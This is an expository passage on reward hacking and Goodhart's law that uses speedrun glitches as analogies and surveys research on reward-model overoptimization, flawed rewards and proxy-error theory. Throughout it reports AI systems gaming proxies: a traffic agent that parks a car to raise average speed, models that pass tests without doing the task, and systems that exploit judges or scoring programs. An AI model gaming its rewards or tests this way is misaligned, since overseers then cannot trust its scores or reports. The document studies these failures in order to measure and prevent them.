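Wolf and colleagues also tested training without resetting the language model between rounds. In one version, the model kept what it had learned and continued training against the new reward model. It exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. As a compromise, another version started each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result. This version improved steadily on average, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong did not recover.

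The most reliable method was to go back to the original language model each time. This is like deleting Thacker's character after fixing the bug instead of letting him keep the wishes. It also discards anything useful the model learned, a limitation Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. Restarting a large training run could be very expensive, so a developer who finds an exploit late would be tempted to fix the score and keep training the same model.

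### Repairing tests and training environments

Automated tests and simulated environments are easier to repair than human judgment. If an AI system passes a test without doing what the task required, the developer can correct the test. In OpenAI's boat race, for example, rewarding progress along the course would remove the incentive to circle for power-ups. Unlike punishment, this repair doesn't depend on a monitor catching the cheat.

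Developers have several advantages that software maintainers lack. They usually control every copy of the test, so a fix takes effect immediately, and they can pause training while they work. They can also find out how often the system used the exploit by rescoring saved answers with the corrected test and seeing which ones lose their high scores. Control over the system appears to matter a lot. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, while most of the flaws it found in other people's open-source projects have no confirmed patch.

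A repair can also remove behavior worth keeping. If the developers of *Ocarina of Time* had treated fast backwards walking as a bug, they would have removed a technique that many runners consider fair. In AI training, a test that rejects every unexpected solution would discourage good ideas as well as cheating. Somebody has to decide whether a surprising answer meets the goal, and that takes much longer than checking whether it passed the test.

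Developers can estimate how many flaws they are missing by planting some on purpose, as Efroni did to measure cheating. Suppose they plant 50 flaws in a set of tests, and a review team that doesn't know where they are finds 40, or 80%. If the team also finds 120 real flaws, the tests probably had about 150 real flaws in total, so about 30 remain. If the planted flaws are easier to notice than the real ones, more than 30 remain.

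### When repair comes too late

People can repair only the exploits they notice. Thacker's was unusually easy to spot because the server announced every wish. If he had made fewer wishes, other players might not have noticed for weeks. An exploit in a proxy can be harder to spot because it produces a high score, as real success would. Repair will therefore tend to remove the obvious exploits first and leave those that look most like good work.

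How much a quick repair helps depends on how the damage builds up. Suppose an AI system uses an exploit 100 times a day, and each use costs somebody $10. The loss is $3,000 if people fix the flaw after three days and $30,000 if they take thirty. But if the first use destroys records that nobody has copied, fixing the flaw an hour later protects other people's records without recovering the ones already lost.

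## Does a deeper exploit mean a wider gap between proxy and goal?

Even if stronger search finds deeper exploits, we would need to know that deeper exploits do more damage to the goal before concluding that powerful AI will drive proxies far from their goals. We can't learn this from speedrunning, because its leaderboards record only finishing times, which are the proxy, and nobody scores runs on how much of the intended game the player still played.

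Even without such scores, deeper exploits seem only loosely linked to wider gaps between proxy and goal. The 2012 warp in *Ocarina of Time* already skipped nearly everything the developers had built. By 2020 a newer glitch had more than halved the completion time, which is the proxy, but the gap could hardly widen because almost none of the intended game was left to skip.

### Deep but harmless, shallow but costly

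Arbitrary code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* is as deep as an exploit of that game can be, but it harms nobody. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a shallow exploit that does real harm. In a traffic simulation, an agent was trained to control a car joining a highway. The goal was short commutes, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car before the highway and leave it there.

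A made-up example shows why this increases the reward. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 travel at 50 km/h. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 60 km/h and the average over all 21 is about 57, but the passenger in the waiting car never gets home. The agent used no bug, only a very ordinary control action, stopping a car.

The flaw in the reward can also be small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slight credit for a useful intermediate step can cause a severe loss. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points each time it reaches its goal and needs 100 steps to reach it again, so it averages 10 points per step. The designer also gives it 50 points for every step it spends at a halfway point. That is only a twentieth of the main reward, but an agent that stays there forever earns 50 points per step instead of 10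 and never reaches the goal again.

The loss depends on what people wanted and what the reward left out, so researchers have to measure it separately from the exploit's depth.

### A curve that rises and then falls

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As in the later study by Wolf and colleagues, a large reward model stood in for human judges and supplied the "gold" score. Gao and colleagues optimized a language model against smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and measured how the gold score changed.

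They measured the amount of optimization by how far the language model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the optimized model's chance of giving answer x, and Q(x) is the starting model's chance, then:

KL = sum over all answers x of P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence between two models is zero if they behave identically. If a model used to choose each of two answers half the time and now chooses one of them 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37.

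One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Here the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The other was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly further optimization lowers the true reward. On the best-of-n curve, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

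| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

In this example, going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 loses less than a tenth of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further because each update builds on the last. Its curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), but we can't compare the two methods' curves directly because the same KL divergence can mean very different amounts of optimization in each.

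Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They also found that larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the true reward fell less.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports a result that goes against the idea that a stronger optimizer opens a wider gap. When a language model of 6 billion parameters replaced one of 1.2 billion, the gold score, which stands in for the true reward, peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. However, the paper compares only two sizes and cautions against extrapolating. Its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and the curves might not hold for models that can.

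### Losses that arrive suddenly

Pan and colleagues found a stronger effect of capability. They built nine flawed rewards across four settings: traffic, a simulated epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They then trained agents of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five, including the merging car, it fell abruptly once the agents passed a certain size, so extrapolating from the smaller agents would not have predicted the drop.

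In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration lowered its true reward but left its proxy reward about the same. A leaderboard that recorded only the proxy, as speedrunning leaderboards do, would have shown little change.

The exploit most like a speedrunning glitch appeared in a task where the true reward did not fall as agents grew. In *Riverraid*, one proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents found a bug in the simulator that held the plane still at the start of the level while time passed, which was a deeper exploit than stopping a car.

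The researchers designed the rewards to be flawed, so we shouldn't read five out of nine as a general rate. But the results show that a strong correlation between proxy and goal is not enough to prevent exploitation. The two were positively correlated in most of the settings, including some where the agents later exploited the proxy.

### What later experiments found

The rise and fall has appeared in several other settings, though the exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so we can't rely on either far outside the range of the data.

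In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers grew. These problems have correct answers, so the test doesn't need a gold model to stand in for the goal. When the selection method also penalized unfamiliar-looking answers, accuracy kept improving. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows when best-of-n sampling must eventually lower the true reward, and gives a method for choosing n to avoid this.

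The height of the peak depends on how much the proxy has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, their theory says that the gain in true reward grows roughly as:

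√( min( log M, K ) )

So either too little optimization or too little data can limit the gain. Once K passes log M, more optimization can't help. The best gains in the experiment closely followed the square root of log M. But this means the gains grow slowly with data, since 500 times as many comparisons raises that square root by only 40%. The theory gives only an upper limit on the gain, and doesn't predict how far the true reward will fall afterwards. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a language model.

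The clearest exceptions are in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a study of creative writing. The proxies were language models that judged which of two stories was better. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first, while "Answer-Only" judges just gave a verdict. A larger gold judge rated the results on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess. In one run with a Thinking judge, the gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold judge would prefer a story from the peak to one from the end about 85% of the time.

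The effect of a stronger writer depended on the judge. With a Thinking judge, the largest writing model peaked after about 130 training steps, the next largest after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run, as we would expect if larger models exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. With an Answer-Only judge, larger writers got higher ratings. The Thinking judges had been more accurate on a fixed set of stories, so accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show how well a judge will hold up when a writer is trained against it.

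The gold rating can miss a loss in quality. In one setup, 94% of the stories written at the peak rating with an Answer-Only judge began with the same line. A person reading many of them would probably have noticed the repetition, but the gold judge did not count it as a problem. When Raychev and colleagues repeated the comparison of the two kinds of judge with a different model rating the stories, the Answer-Only side won just 42 of 80 comparisons.

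Other studies from 2026 also disagree about the effect of capability. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' results on visible and held-out tests. Weak and strong models both did very well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the held-out ones, so their gap was smaller, though never zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models exploited an improved reward less, but that a badly designed one still pointed the wrong way at the largest size, 32 billion parameters. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, reports a threshold similar to those Pan and colleagues found. Visible reward hacking appeared only once models were large enough to show measurable signs of predicting what the evaluator would accept.

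These results are easier to reconcile if we separate a model's ability from how hard training optimizes the reward. A more capable model can do more of the real task, which narrows the gap, but it can also find more flaws in the reward, which widens it. The outcome depends on the quality of the reward and how hard training optimizes it. There is good evidence that optimizing a fixed, learned proxy hard enough often lowers the true reward, but nobody has found a formula that predicts the size of the drop across different tasks, judges and training methods.

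### When must the goal suffer?

A theorem could show that the loss is unavoidable, at least under some conditions. The best-known attempt is *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so an optimizer eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another.

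"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimizer could score higher by lowering a missing attribute further to raise a measured one.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, and none of the four can fall below zero. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the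 other two are at zero. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall, and in this example an incomplete proxy is enough to produce it.

By the second theorem, true utility eventually falls below any given level if some missing attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires compactness, which roughly means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you must eventually either run out of resources or push utility below any given level.

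The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because an attribute missing from the proxy may not have far to fall. In Neth's example, people care about the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy measures only happiness. Fully optimizing the proxy leaves happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. If both started at 3, the total drops from 6 to 4.25, but if both started at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25 even though the condition holds.

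The condition is also too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, but a proxy could still do harm within that limit.

Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. Under Actual Balance, some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimizing the proxy will eventually leave us worse off than we are now.

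Neth's objections seem right, and the new condition is clearer, but it assumes much of what we want to know. Whether losing an unmeasured attribute would outweigh every possible gain is a factual question about each proxy. The results also describe only where optimization ends up, not how soon the harm begins, as Neth acknowledges, so a system that stops early might never reach it.

The *Ocarina of Time* warp illustrates the first theorem well, but it can't show whether Actual Balance holds for any proxy that people rely on.

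### Rare but enormous errors

Another line of theory concerns how often a proxy's error is very large. The proxy score can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Extreme errors are rare, but they are much more common if X has a heavy tail than if it has a light one, like that of a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that this difference can determine whether heavy optimization is useful, useless or harmful.

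For example, suppose V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the error X is independent of V, and we keep only options whose proxy score is above some threshold. In the light-tailed case, X follows the same distribution as V. In the heavy-tailed case, X is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x².

| Proxy score must exceed | Average true value, light-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
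|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

If the errors have light tails, half of every high score is real, so the true value keeps rising even as the gap between proxy and goal grows from about 2 to about 50. A widening gap therefore doesn't always mean that people are losing anything. If the errors have heavy tails, nearly every very high score comes from a huge error, and the true value falls back to what a random choice would give.

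*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. It also shows that heavy tails can defeat a common safeguard, penalizing a language model for its KL divergence from its starting point. In the heavy-tailed example, errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a million. A model that raises this to 1 in 100 adds at least 10 points to its average score, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. It could gain as much by producing errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence would then be only about 0.00015, so the penalty would be tiny.

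Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But the models were small by current standards, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. The favourable theorem also assumes that the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice.

The assumption that the goal and the error are independent matters a great deal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that the goal still improves without limit when both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error. They also built a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to come with low true values. In that example, the true value falls towards its minimum roughly as 1/m^(b − 1), where m is the proxy threshold and a larger b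 means a lighter tail, so a lighter tail makes the outcome worse. At a threshold of 10, the true value is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.0001 if b is 5.

Tails also suggest that deeper exploits would matter most when a score has no upper limit. A shallow exploit might add a few points, but an AI system that controls the scoring program could enter any number the program accepts. The error could then be extremely large, so depth would probably widen the gap. A cap on the score prevents this runaway error, as Kwa and colleagues point out, but a system could still pass a capped test without doing the task.

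### From a lower score to a catastrophe

None of these experiments produced anything like a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They then look for conditions under which a very capable system would cause a catastrophe by optimizing a fixed reward based on outcomes. They prove that a safe reward must contain at least a certain amount of information about what people want:

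bits needed ≥ (bits to tell safe performance from arbitrary performance) / (chance of attaining the most attainable outcome)

The chance in the denominator is an average over the environments the system might face. A reward has to rank many outcomes correctly because most of them won't be available.

Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on numbers nobody has measured. Suppose true value runs up to 1, safe performance means at least 0.5, and optimizing an arbitrary reward yields about 0.001. The numerator is then about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one in a million chance, a safe reward needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. If the chance is one in a trillion, a safe reward needs at least 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think realistic requirements are far larger still.

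The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about similar ones. The paper relaxes this assumption in an extension and argues that the requirement would still be huge, but that argument assumes similar outcomes are about equally attainable. The theorem states the concern precisely but doesn't show that actual AI systems meet its conditions.

They also prove that a suitable imperfect reward can leave people better off than before if the system's capabilities are limited enough. This agrees with the early part of the measured curves, where optimizing the proxy helps.

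Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) helps us judge how serious these losses are. It compares a system's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and with the usually much worse results of pursuing something unrelated to human preferences. In its examples, a catastrophe means that an AI system undoes benefits people have already achieved. A language model that has declined from its peak but still performs better than it did at the start has not undone such benefits.

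### What speedruns still add

Speedruns still vividly illustrate the existence claim, but they provide no evidence about whether a loss will be gradual or sudden, where it will begin, or how large it will become.

A researcher could try to get such evidence by choosing a goal, such as the share of dungeons completed, and scoring every past record run on it. This would give a curve of proxy against goal, but its shape would depend on the goal chosen.
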